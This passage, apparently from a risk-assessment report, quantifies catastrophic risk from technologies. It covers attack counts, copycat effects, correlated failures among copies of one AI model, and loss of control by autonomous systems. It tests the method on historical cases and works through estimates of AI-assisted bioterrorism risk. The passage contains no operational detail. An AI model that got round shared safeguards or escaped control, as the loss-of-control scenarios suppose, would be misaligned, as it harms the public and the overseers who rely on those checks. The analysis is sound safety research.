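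### Differences between actors and uncertainty about P

Sotos remarks that variation in P lowers the chance of survival, which is true when P differs between actors. If two people each have a 10 per cent chance of triggering a catastrophe, the chance that neither does is 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none, the average is the same but that chance falls to 80 per cent. In general, a product of numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal.

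For small probabilities, the effect hardly matters. In Sotos's example, the chance of surviving one year is 98.22 per cent if 179,765 people share the risk equally and 98.20 per cent if one person carries all of it.

The effect reverses when every actor has the same P and the assessor doesn't know what it is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent every year or 3 per cent every year, an average of 2 per cent. A known risk of 2 per cent a year would give a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century (0.98¹⁰⁰). The uncertain risk gives 21 per cent, the average of 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰).

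This follows from Jensen's inequality. The average value of a convex function (one whose graph curves upwards) is at least as large as its value at the average input (UBC Okanagan, *Jensen's Inequality*). The chance of surviving t years is qᵗ, where q is the chance of surviving one year, and qᵗ is convex. The same mathematics applies in insurance, where *Quantifying the 2027 Solvency II Risk Margin Reform* (2026) finds that uncertainty about how long obligations persist raises the average risk margin, an allowance for the cost of holding capital against those obligations.

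Surviving also provides information about the risk. *Hazard and Survival* gives a medical example in which a patient may belong to a group with slower or faster disease progression. The estimated risk of progression starts at 2 per cent a year. Each year without progression makes the slower group more likely, and by the fifth year the estimate is 1.96 per cent. A civilisation that faced either a 1 per cent or a 3 per cent annual risk and survived for a century could lower its estimate to about 1.2 per cent, provided the true risk had stayed constant.

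When a value is as uncertain as Sotos's P, averaging it before calculating the chance of survival can give a very different result from averaging afterwards. Suppose that P is equally likely to be one in a million, one in ten million or one in a hundred million. Putting the average of these values into Sotos's formula gives a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving a century. The correct method is to calculate survival for each value and then average the results, which gives 33 per cent. Over a single year, the two methods give similar chances of catastrophe, 6.4 and 6.1 per cent respectively.

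Uncertainty about P raises the average chance of survival only because P might be low, but it doesn't make the world safer. If P is one in a million, civilisation will almost certainly not last a century, whatever the assessor believes.

### How many events a catastrophe takes

Sotos's assumption that one trigger is enough fits bio-doom but not easy nukes, which would take hundreds of attacks to devastate civilisation. Power can enter the calculation as the number of events that a catastrophe requires, with a more powerful technology requiring fewer. If the threshold is 10,000 deaths and each attack kills 1,000 people, a catastrophe takes ten attacks within the period.

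For many independent actors who each have a small chance of attacking, the number of attacks is close to a Poisson distribution. If λ is the expected number in a year, the chance of exactly n is

e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The table gives the results for an expected 3 and 6 attacks a year. The figures are illustrations and don't describe any real technology.

| Attacks required for a catastrophe | Chance with 3 expected | Chance with 6 expected |
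|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 95% | 99.8% |
| At least 5 | 18% | 71% |
| At least 10 | 0.1% | 8% |

When 3 attacks are expected and one is enough to cause a catastrophe, doubling the number of attackers makes little difference, because a catastrophe is already likely. If it takes ten attacks, doubling the number of attackers makes a catastrophe about 76 times as likely. An increase in power can matter even more. If each attack did twice the harm, five would be enough instead of ten, and the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 18 per cent.

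If only some events would exceed the threshold on their own, the assessor can multiply λ by their share, P(H > T | one use). *Survivorship curves and existential risk* does this for natural disasters that strike at a rate λ, each with a chance p of killing the whole population. The population's chance of surviving t years is e^(−pλt). This formula covers only catastrophes that a single event causes. An assessor who also counts the combined harm of several smaller events would have to simulate them.

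### Copycats and other links between attacks

The Poisson figures assume that one attack doesn't affect the chance of another. With easy nukes, Bostrom expects the first attack to make others more likely, because everyone would then know that a person could destroy a city.

Suppose that there are on average 1.5 unprompted attacks a year, and that every attack, including a copycat attack, inspires another 0.5 attacks on average. The expected total is still 3 a year (1.5 / (1 − 0.5)), but the attacks are concentrated in fewer years than if they were independent. The chance of at least one attack in a year falls from 95 to 78 per cent, while the chance of at least ten rises from 0.1 to about 5 per cent. An assessor who knew only the average and assumed that attacks were independent would therefore overestimate the danger from a weapon that can cause a catastrophe in one use, and greatly underestimate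 the danger from one that needs ten.

Not knowing λ has a similar effect. If λ is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its average is 3, but the chance of at least one attack is 81 per cent and the chance of at least ten is 1.6 per cent. Uncertainty about a shared rate therefore raises the chance of survival when a single event would be fatal, as in Sotos's model, but can lower it when a catastrophe requires many events.

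Attacks close together may also do more harm than the same attacks spread over decades. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* points out that a population still recovering from one disaster is vulnerable to smaller ones. Hospitals that could cope with one epidemic every ten years might not cope with three at once. Shovelain and Turchin describe a case in which many people release viruses at about the same time, and the total harm is a global catastrophe even though no single virus would have caused one.

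A first attack can also reduce the risk of later ones, because governments may respond by guarding materials, arresting would-be imitators or banning a product. An assessor therefore has to estimate how quickly defenders would act compared with copycats. Defenders may have enough time if an attack takes a year to prepare, but probably not if it takes an afternoon.

### Autonomy as a second source of events

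In Sotos's model, every event starts with a person. A system that acts on its own can cause harm nobody intended, so the number of systems matters as well as the number of people.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 autonomous systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure in a given year. The expected number of failures that year is ten. The chance of at least one depends on whether the systems fail for separate reasons or because of a shared fault.

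| | Independent faults | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.995% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

Independent faults would be far more dangerous than a shared fault if one failure could cause a catastrophe, but only the shared fault would be a threat if it took thousands of failures at once. Independent faults also give warning, since the company would see about ten failures a year and could learn from them. A shared fault would probably cause no failures for centuries before causing 10,000 on the same day.

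Sienicki and Sienicki expect some AI failures to be correlated if essential institutions come to depend on the same models or infrastructure. Copies of one model, for example, may all respond dangerously to the same input. Even a small shared risk raises the chance that every system fails together. If nine-tenths of each system's risk came from separate faults and one-tenth from a shared fault, that chance would be 1 in 10,000. The company would still see about nine failures in a typical year, which might convince it that failures were common but manageable.

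Safeguards can share faults too. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand if they were independent. If they depended on the same network connection and failed only when it did, they would all fail together one time in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore consider the number of safeguards less informative than what each one depends on.

Autonomy also changes the risk of misuse. A technology that spreads by itself does more harm per release, so a catastrophe requires fewer releases. An autonomous agent lets one person make more attempts. But a single arrest could stop all of that person's attempts, so 100 attempts by one attacker are not equivalent to one attempt each by 100 attackers.

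### One product or several routes

Sienicki and Sienicki's objection to multiplying the factors applies not only to autonomy. A system with no tools of its own can still cause harm through people who act on its output, and a single action can have lasting effects even if the system then stops running.

They propose a separate function for each route instead of one product. Their function for a misaligned autonomous system includes its capability, autonomy, affordances, persistence and strategic competence, along with the degree of misalignment and the weakness of safeguards. Their function for misuse leaves out autonomy, persistence and strategic competence, and adds the severity of the misuse. Other functions cover failures within organisations and competition between developers. The resulting scores don't rank anything, and nobody has calibrated them as probabilities, so they show what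 to investigate but not how large the risk is.

An assessor can get the numbers by applying Sotos's approach to each route separately, because multiplication is still sound within a route. For misuse, the assessor could multiply the expected number of attempts a year by the share that would exceed the threshold. For loss of control, the calculation would start with the number of systems.

The table combines three routes for an invented technology. The misuse figure uses the earlier example of one attempt every ten years, and the loss-of-control figure uses the 10,000 systems with independent faults. All three rows must use the same threshold.

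| Route | Events a year | Share that exceed the threshold | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.005 |
| Accident | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | | 0.0062 |

The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is then 6.0 per cent (1 − e^(−0.062)). If the systems had no autonomy and the other rows stayed the same, loss of control would contribute nothing, but the chance would still be 5.8 per cent. Simply multiplying the three factors together would have given a chance of zero. Misuse accounts for about four-fifths of the total, even though it has by far the fewest events, because each attempt is much more likely to exceed the threshold.

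The assessor has to avoid counting the same event twice. For example, an attack by an agent that escaped a criminal's control could appear under both misuse and loss of control. A simple rule, such as assigning each event to the route where it began, prevents this.

The routes can also share causes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition may weaken safeguards, which could raise the risk on every route at once. Suppose there is a one in four chance of a race between developers, and a race would multiply all three rates by five. The chance of catastrophe within ten years would be 27 per cent with a race and 6 per cent without one, or 11 per cent overall. An assessor who considered only the case without a race would report about half the overall risk.

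## Checking the method against past technologies

If power, autonomy and access explain catastrophic risk, the technologies that rate highest on them should have done the most harm. The table gives rough ratings for six technologies with a known record. People who rate a technology after learning what happened tend to find a good fit, so cases where the ratings don't match the record are more informative.

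| Technology | Power of one use | Autonomy | Access | What the ratings suggest | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Low | Nine states | Rare use, enormous harm | No use in war since 1945, but near misses |
| Chemical and biological weapons in terrorists' hands | Moderate to very high | Low, unless the agent is contagious | A few skilled groups and insiders | Occasional attacks, some with mass deaths | Fewer than 30 deaths in the two best-known cases |
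| Dynamite | Low | None | Almost anyone | Many small attacks | Thousands killed or injured over decades |
| Kalashnikov rifle | Low | None | Very wide | Many small attacks | Heavy losses in wars between organised groups |
| Computer worms | Low for lives, high for property | High | Skilled programmers | Fast, widespread damage | About 10 billion dollars from one worm |
| Influenza virus kept in laboratories | High | Very high | A few laboratories | Rare releases that can each start a pandemic | One probable release, perhaps 700,000 deaths |

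### Nuclear weapons

Nine states had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and kept more than 2,000 of them on high alert, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). No terrorist group is known to have obtained one. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin treats nuclear weapons as a product of "closed" innovation. She explains that they are expensive, rare and difficult to build, and that governments guard them with secret programmes and security clearances. Aum Shinrikyo got no further than buying land in Australia where it meant to look for uranium, as Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

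Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but this record does not show that the risk is low. Since 1945, states have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years. If each state had a 1 in 500 chance of starting a nuclear war in any year, the expected number of wars over that period would be one, and the chance of seeing none would be 37 per cent (e⁻¹). Even if the annual chance were 3 in 500, the chance of seeing none would be 5 per cent (e⁻³), and nine states at that rate would together run about a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war every year.

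Near misses are more informative about the risk. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and planes surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 when it surfaced to charge its batteries. According to accounts published by the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer blocking the stairway delayed him. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

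The evidence that Arkhipov refused to approve a launch is less clear than popular accounts suggest. The men who reported the captain's order did not witness the exchange between the two officers, and Arkhipov's only known public account leaves out his own part in it.

The incident also suggests that a count of nuclear-armed states can understate access. Four submarines had sailed for Cuba with a nuclear torpedo each, so four captains had a weapon that could have started a nuclear war. To use invented figures, if there had been ten incidents this dangerous since 1945, each with a one in 20 chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would have been 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Luck could therefore explain much of a record without nuclear use, even when very few people hold the weapons.

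### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

By 1995 Aum Shinrikyo had what an assessor would look for in a dangerous group: about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars to spend on weapons, scientifically trained leaders and a wish to bring about the apocalypse. Yet its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway that year killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). A fourteenth victim died in 2020. An attack on Matsumoto in 1994 had killed seven, and an earlier attempt to assassinate a rival religious leader had failed when the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers.

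Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons appear to have harmed nobody. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used key insiders' accounts to examine the sect's difficulties in *Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, thinks the sect most likely never obtained a harmful strain. The programme's head had studied virology but lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria. Even with a harmful strain, the sect would probably have failed at a later stage, such as growing it or spreading it effectively.

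A series of such obstacles can stop a well-funded group even if none of them is very hard. A group with a 50 per cent chance of passing each of five stages has only about a 3 per cent chance of passing them all (0.5⁵). Chemical weapons seem to have posed fewer such obstacles. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared making the weapons to following a recipe, at least for people with the right training, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

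A similar group would not necessarily fail. Bleek attributes much of the sect's failure to bungling, which a more careful group might avoid. The sect also kept trying after each failure, and outside defences did little to stop it. Police took samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and sickened 17 others. The Justice Department (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, had acted alone. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a review found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask at the institute, but that the data did not rule out other sources. Ivins had died in 2008 without a trial, and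 the review took no position on his guilt.

If the Justice Department was right, one insider succeeded where a wealthy sect had failed because his job had already given him the skill, the material and the laboratory. An estimate of access that started from the general public would have missed him, and restrictions meant to keep outsiders away from pathogens would not have stopped him. The letters also did far less harm than an expert might have done, so the attacker's ability is a poor guide to the harm he intended.

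### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Dynamite was far less powerful than nuclear weapons but available to many more people. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867 for civilian use, and the public could soon buy it, in Oregon for 36 cents a pound. Cronin calls this "open" innovation, in which ordinary people can buy a technology, experiment with it and find uses its inventor never planned. In her account, dynamite started the first global wave of modern terrorism. The attacks killed or injured thousands of civilians on every continent except Antarctica, and the violence included dozens of assassinations of presidents, prime ministers and monarchs.

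In *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, a review of Cronin's book, Hammes (2020) notes that Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings, most of them within 150 miles of a factory that made high explosives. This fits the idea that access drives attacks, though the factories also tended to be in industrial regions, where labour disputes and anarchist politics were common. Hammes adds that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while in the United States they continued until the country addressed the grievances behind them.

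Sotos had to guess P, the yearly chance that any one person attacks, but the American figures allow a rough check. Anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about 3.2 a year. The population in 1900 was about 76 million, so there was one bombing a year for every 24 million people. This rate lies between the two values of P used with Sotos's formula, one in ten million and one in a hundred million. The true rate was probably higher, because the count leaves out bombers with other motives. But most of these bombers wanted to kill particular enemies or frighten a government, and far fewer people would want to end civilisation.

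Dynamite never came close to killing 15 per cent of the world's population. One of the deadliest attacks, on Wall Street in 1920, killed 30 people by Hammes's count. Killing that share of the 1900 population would have taken about 8 million attacks on that scale. If the 1,291 bombings cover the same 67 years as the American figures, there were about 19 a year, and at that rate 8 million would have taken about 400,000 years. The method gives the right result for dynamite, at least for direct harm.

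Indirect harm is harder to judge. Cronin points out that cheap weapons, fast communications and the habit of small-group violence had spread around the world by June 1914, when an assassin shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary. She does not say that dynamite caused the First World War, and the assassin used a pistol. But the assassination gave governments the occasion for a war that killed about one per cent of humanity. Counting only the people he shot would put the harm at two deaths, those of the archduke and his wife.

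The Kalashnikov spread differently, because states made it and handed it out. According to Hammes, factories in the Soviet bloc, Egypt and China supplied a light, reliable and simple rifle that let small groups match government troops at close range. One person with a rifle can kill dozens at most. Far more people died in civil wars, where thousands of people with rifles acted together. A formula for independent attackers does not account for this cooperation.

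*Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) discusses Cronin's book, which covers this history at length. Avant objects that the book assumes states mostly use force for good and overlooks how technology helps them do harm. The same criticism applies to any estimate of access that counts only terrorists and criminals. Avant adds that the features that attract attackers, such as low cost and ease of use, also make a technology useful to everyone else.

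### Computer worms

One person can release a worm. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to spread quietly from computer to computer. Administrators might try to block it by making a machine report that it already had the worm, so he made the worm copy itself one time in seven even when a machine reported an infection. This was far too often, and copies piled up until the computers slowed to a halt. The worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

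Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It destroyed data on the machines it reached and spread far beyond Ukraine, and the White House put the damage at about 10 billion dollars. NotPetya therefore did at least a thousand times as much damage as the Morris worm, although both spread by themselves. This was partly because NotPetya was built to destroy data. Companies had also come to depend on their computers, so a worm of the same design could do more harm in 2017 than in 1988.

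Access had also widened, in a way few assessors would have predicted. NotPetya relied partly on an attack tool that America's National Security Agency had developed in secret and unknown hackers had then published. A closed technology that consists of information can become open overnight, because anyone can copy it once it is published, whereas stealing a warhead gives the thief only that warhead.

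The damage exceeded the 1 billion dollar threshold in California's law but fell far short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Defences are part of the reason it wasn't greater, since organisations that had installed the latest fixes and separated their networks lost less. Luck also helped. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy of key records in Ghana, which had survived because a power cut had taken the machine holding it offline.

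### The 1977 influenza pandemic

In 1977, a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. A common but rough estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses mutate constantly as they spread, so most researchers infer that this one had spent the intervening 27 years in a freezer.

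How the H1N1 virus got out is still disputed. Chinese and Soviet laboratories denied being the source, and the World Health Organization accepted this at the time. Some scientists suspect a laboratory accident. Others suspect a vaccine trial that used live virus, since a swine flu scare in 1976 had revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004 that a Chinese colleague had told him of trials in which several thousand military recruits were exposed to the live virus. The biosecurity researchers Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial or vaccine development was a more likely source than a laboratory accident. In either case, a few people who meant well would have started the pandemic by accident.

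If so, one mistake killed more people than all the dynamite bombings, chemical attacks and worms described above. Access to the virus was narrow and nobody wanted to cause harm, so the death toll came from its ability to spread. The toll could have been much higher, but many people over about 25 were still immune because H1N1 had circulated until 1957.

A single event is not enough to estimate precisely how often such releases happen. Scientists first isolated a human influenza virus in 1933, and one pandemic caused by research in the 93 years since is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 6 per cent a year. Covid-19 might be a second case, though its origin is also disputed.

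### Restraint and luck

Several things that kept these death tolls down are not separate factors in the method, but the estimates for the existing factors can account for most of them. Tacit knowledge reduces the number of people who can make a technology work, so it belongs in access. Immunity and software fixes reduce the harm from each use, so they belong in power. Deterrence and norms affect how many of the people who could attack would do so.

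Deterrence and norms are hard to tell apart, because a leader who doesn't use a weapon may fear retaliation or may think the weapon is wrong. Deterrence alone can't easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since neither opponent could have replied in kind. A norm against nuclear use probably played a part. Norms seem to have restrained Aum Shinrikyo much less. According to Bleek, its leaders moved from killing individuals to attacking crowds with little sign of inhibition. An assessor who estimated restraint from the behaviour of states would expect too much of it from apocalyptic sects.

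None of the factors should include luck, because luck is the difference between what was likely and what happened. An assessor who uses the actual death toll as the expected one mistakenly counts the power cut in Ghana as a safeguard.

### The sceptics' case

Bostrom and Joy warned that technology would let ever smaller groups do ever greater harm. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has not yet seen a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago.

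He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, who plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

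Modern cases give Kelly some support. In 2015 a co-pilot killed 149 other people by crashing an airliner, but in 2003 a man killed 192 by starting a fire on a subway train in Daegu, South Korea. Fire is one of the oldest technologies, although the crowded subway train was modern.

The lack of a trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the worst attacks are rare. Suppose the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that killed 10,000 people was 0.5 per cent for 30 years and then doubled to 1 per cent for the next 30. There would be a 64 per cent chance (e^(−0.45)) of no such attack in those 60 years, and in that case the data would show no trend even though the risk had doubled. Hanson's point still counts against the claim that the historical record already shows the danger rising.

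Base rates, the frequencies of past events of the same kind, support a broader version of the sceptics' case. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade, which implies a chance of about 2 per cent a year. The chance was roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, so for events that killed 10 per cent it was about 0.2 per cent a year. For Bostrom's 15 per cent, the same rule gives 0.13 per cent a year, or about one in eight per century.

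All of these events were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt concludes that the mere existence of a technology can't raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe of this size. This conclusion depends partly on how one classifies the events. For example, the Second World War counts as a war, although it killed about 3 per cent of humanity, largely with industrial weapons.

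Steinhardt finds that most past catastrophes began on a very large scale, involved organisms that copied themselves, or came from large groups of people acting together. He does not infer that new technologies are safe. Engineered pathogens also copy themselves, and he argues that AI could both copy itself and act together in large groups. Self-copying is a form of autonomy, so his data support including that factor. They give less support to the fear of lone attackers, since none of the catastrophes in his data began with one.

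### Whether survival is evidence of safety

One reply to the sceptics is that people can't infer safety from their own survival, because anyone who looks back at history will find that humanity has survived, however dangerous that history was. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argues that attitudes to risk developed by trial and error, through disasters that humanity survived, such as epidemics, world wars and the Chernobyl accident. Nobody can learn this way from a disaster that leaves no survivors.

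People disagree about how far this weakens the evidence. One view is that survival is still some evidence of safety, so people whose civilisation has lasted a century can lower their estimate of the annual risk. The opposing view is that people know of only one civilisation and nobody could have observed its extinction, so observing its survival provides no evidence about the risk.

Both sides can accept the historical record as evidence about smaller disasters, because people survive to record them. A terrorist attack that killed 100,000 people would be well documented, so the absence of one is evidence about the weapons terrorists have had so far, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons they have never had. The record also helps little where harm could come in one large step, as with a contagious pathogen, because there may be no medium-sized disasters to give warning before the first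 very large one.

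## Two assessments of AI misuse worked through with numbers

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so assessors can't calculate a rate from past attacks. They can instead estimate each step that would lead to an epidemic and multiply the estimates. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for GovAI, does this only for lone attackers, meaning one to five people whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

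### Righetti's six parameters

The calculation multiplies six numbers:

people × laboratory success × practical success × willingness × escalation × deaths

The number of people includes those with the relevant education and enough money. Righetti estimates about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. These are among the most reliable figures in the calculation because they start from American data on graduates.

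Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. Experts' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. Righetti chose 20 per cent for the biologists, 1 per cent for the science graduates and 0.1 per cent for everyone else. These rates are low partly because most people give up. Of those who put in a month's work, Righetti expects about a third to last three months and 8 per cent to last a year.

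Practical success is the share of those people who could also manage it without ideal conditions, when they would have to set up the laboratory themselves and escape detection. Righetti used other difficult crimes as a guide. For example, terrorists succeeded in 45 per cent of 581 recorded attempts to get an unconventional weapon, and thieves in 18 of 23 elaborate heists. Anyone who can do the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average criminal, so Righetti adjusted the rates upwards, to 65 per cent for the biologists and 26 per cent for the other groups.

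Willingness is the share of capable people who would try in a given year. Righetti found about two people with science degrees in a 30-year period who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they had been able to make one, a rate of 0.01 per million a year. The rate of plots to kill American presidents is closer to 0.1 per million. The estimate for science graduates, 0.03 per million, is between these two rates and also between the two values of P used earlier with Sotos's formula.

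Escalation is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Righetti multiplies a 40 per cent chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker picks it and an 80 per cent chance that it spreads widely. The product is 16 per cent, which the report gives as "about 20 per cent". The last parameter is the average number of deaths in an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million based on the record of natural epidemics.

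In the terms used for other technologies, the first three parameters measure access and the last two measure power. The only autonomy in the calculation is the virus's ability to spread, which is already counted in escalation and deaths.

### The risk without AI

The table multiplies Righetti's central estimates for each group.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
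| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Practical success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it | 19,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.117% | 0.031% | 0.010% |

The total is 0.16 per cent a year, close to the 0.15 per cent that Righetti reports. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the total, although they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the calculation.

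The summary table in Righetti's report describes the practical rates as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the chapter that derives them gives them as success rates. If 65 per cent of capable biologists and 26 per cent of the others failed at this stage, about 306,000 people could carry out an attack. If those were the shares that succeeded, the number would be about 124,000. Righetti reports 89,000, which is closer to the second figure, so the label in the summary table must be a mistake.

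### What AI coaching changes

Righetti then imagines an AI system that passes two tests. In one, a trial shows that AI help lets an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the other, experts rate attack plans written with AI help as satisfactory. Hong and colleagues found no such gain in their laboratory trial of AI models from mid-2025, so Righetti is describing a possible future system.

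In this scenario, laboratory success among science graduates rises from 1 to 11 per cent. Righetti also assumes that success doubles among biologists and rises tenfold among everyone else. Willingness doubles in the two less expert groups, because people may be more inclined to try something that is more likely to work. Practical success stays the same, which is surprising because the AI helps with planning. Righetti reasons that the people who now get through the laboratory stage would be less capable on average, which would roughly cancel the benefit of better plans.

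| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.117% → 0.234% | 0.031% → 0.686% | 0.010% → 0.208% | 0.16% → 1.13% |
| Share of the increase | 12% | 68% | 20% | 100% |

Righetti's own total is 1.05 per cent a year, seven times the estimate without AI. Science graduates account for about two-thirds of the increase, because they outnumber biologists by more than a hundred to one and AI coaching removes much of what was holding them back. The number of people who could make the virus grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk grows less than that because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try.

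Much of the increase depends on the assumption that AI makes people more willing to attack. If AI only made them more capable, the same multiplication would give 0.7 per cent a year instead of 1.1. Righetti also found that increases in capability and willingness reinforce each other. With everything else at its starting value, raising laboratory success among science graduates to 10 per cent left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to one per million left expected deaths below 33,000. Making both changes raised the figure above 100,000.

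Righetti assumes that biologists are ten times as likely to try as science graduates, partly because they know more about what is possible and have a better chance of success. But Amodei believes that the people most able to cause a catastrophe are among the least likely to want one. If biologists were only as willing as science graduates, AI would raise the risk from about 0.05 per cent a year to about 0.9 per cent. The risk with AI would be slightly lower than in Righetti's version, but AI would multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven.

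A further scenario adds AI that helps to discover new viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only slightly further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year because the average epidemic kills four times as many people. Help with discovery therefore raises the risk mostly by adding power, unlike coaching, which mostly widens access.

### Why the medians don't multiply

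Multiplying the chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it. Righetti reports lower totals, 2,000 and 14,000, because they are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 100,000 times, each time drawing a value for every parameter from its range.

The median of a product generally differs from the product of the medians. If two independent numbers are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, both have a median of 2, so the product of their medians is 4, but the median of the nine possible products is 9. The 2.5 million is also an average, which is raised by a few enormous epidemics. Righetti's range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million. If the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve over that range, the median epidemic kills 1 million people.

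The ranges below are much wider than a reader might expect from the central figures. If the judgements behind them are sound, each range has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value.

| | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

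Someone who has to act on a single number should use the mean of the runs, because it takes into account the high runs, which represent real possibilities. Righetti doesn't highlight the mean, but the ranges allow a rough estimate of it. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean chance of an epidemic is about 0.35 per cent a year without AI coaching and 2.6 per cent with it. Mean deaths are roughly 8,000 a year without coaching and 58,000 with it, about four times the medians.

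Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at about 100 billion dollars a year and concludes that such an AI would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But this figure is an average across years, while the definition concerns how much harm occurs. The attacks would kill nobody in most years but might kill a million people in a rare one. It is better to use the 1.05 per cent probability, since any epidemic that killed more than 10,000 people would exceed OpenAI's threshold. None of these figures is relevant to Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, which is 120 times the top of Righetti's range for a single epidemic.

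Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates. With AI coaching, their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is only modest support for Righetti's numbers, because the reviewers had seen those numbers in a draft, which probably drew their answers closer to them, and some of the reviewers' ranges still did not overlap with one another.

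### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

A larger survey asked for the overall risk directly. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

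| Estimate | Event | Without the AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
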